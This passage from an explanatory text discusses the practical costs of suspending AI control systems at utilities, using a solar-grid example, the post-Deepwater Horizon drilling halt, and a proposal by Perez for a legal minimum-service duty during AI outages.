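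Equipment can also come to depend on an AI. Suppose a network's ordinary voltage regulators can handle 100 megawatts of solar power, but the utility has connected 120 because an AI coordinates them. During a suspension, the utility would have to turn away up to 20 megawatts on sunny days. Turning away the full 20 megawatts for five hours a day would waste 3,000 megawatt-hours over a 30-day month, and the solar owners would ask for a restart well before the review was finished.

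The US government's six-month halt to deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster shows how far such costs can spread. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A court objected that the government had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. For the same reason, if one works finds a fault in a vendor's AI, other works that use it should check whether they have the same analyser and limits before they all plan for a month without it. Where the fallback is cheap, they can suspend the AI while they check.

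Perez proposes a legal duty for utilities to maintain a defined minimum service while an AI is out of use, with each sector setting its own level. A utility can set that level itself before it cuts staff or connects more equipment. If it decides that it must be able to run for 30 days without the AI, it has to keep enough trained staff and conventional control capacity to do so. It should also decide what to do on day 31 if nobody has narrowed down the cause. By then, it may be sensible to remove the AI permanently and make the fallback the normal way of running the plant.
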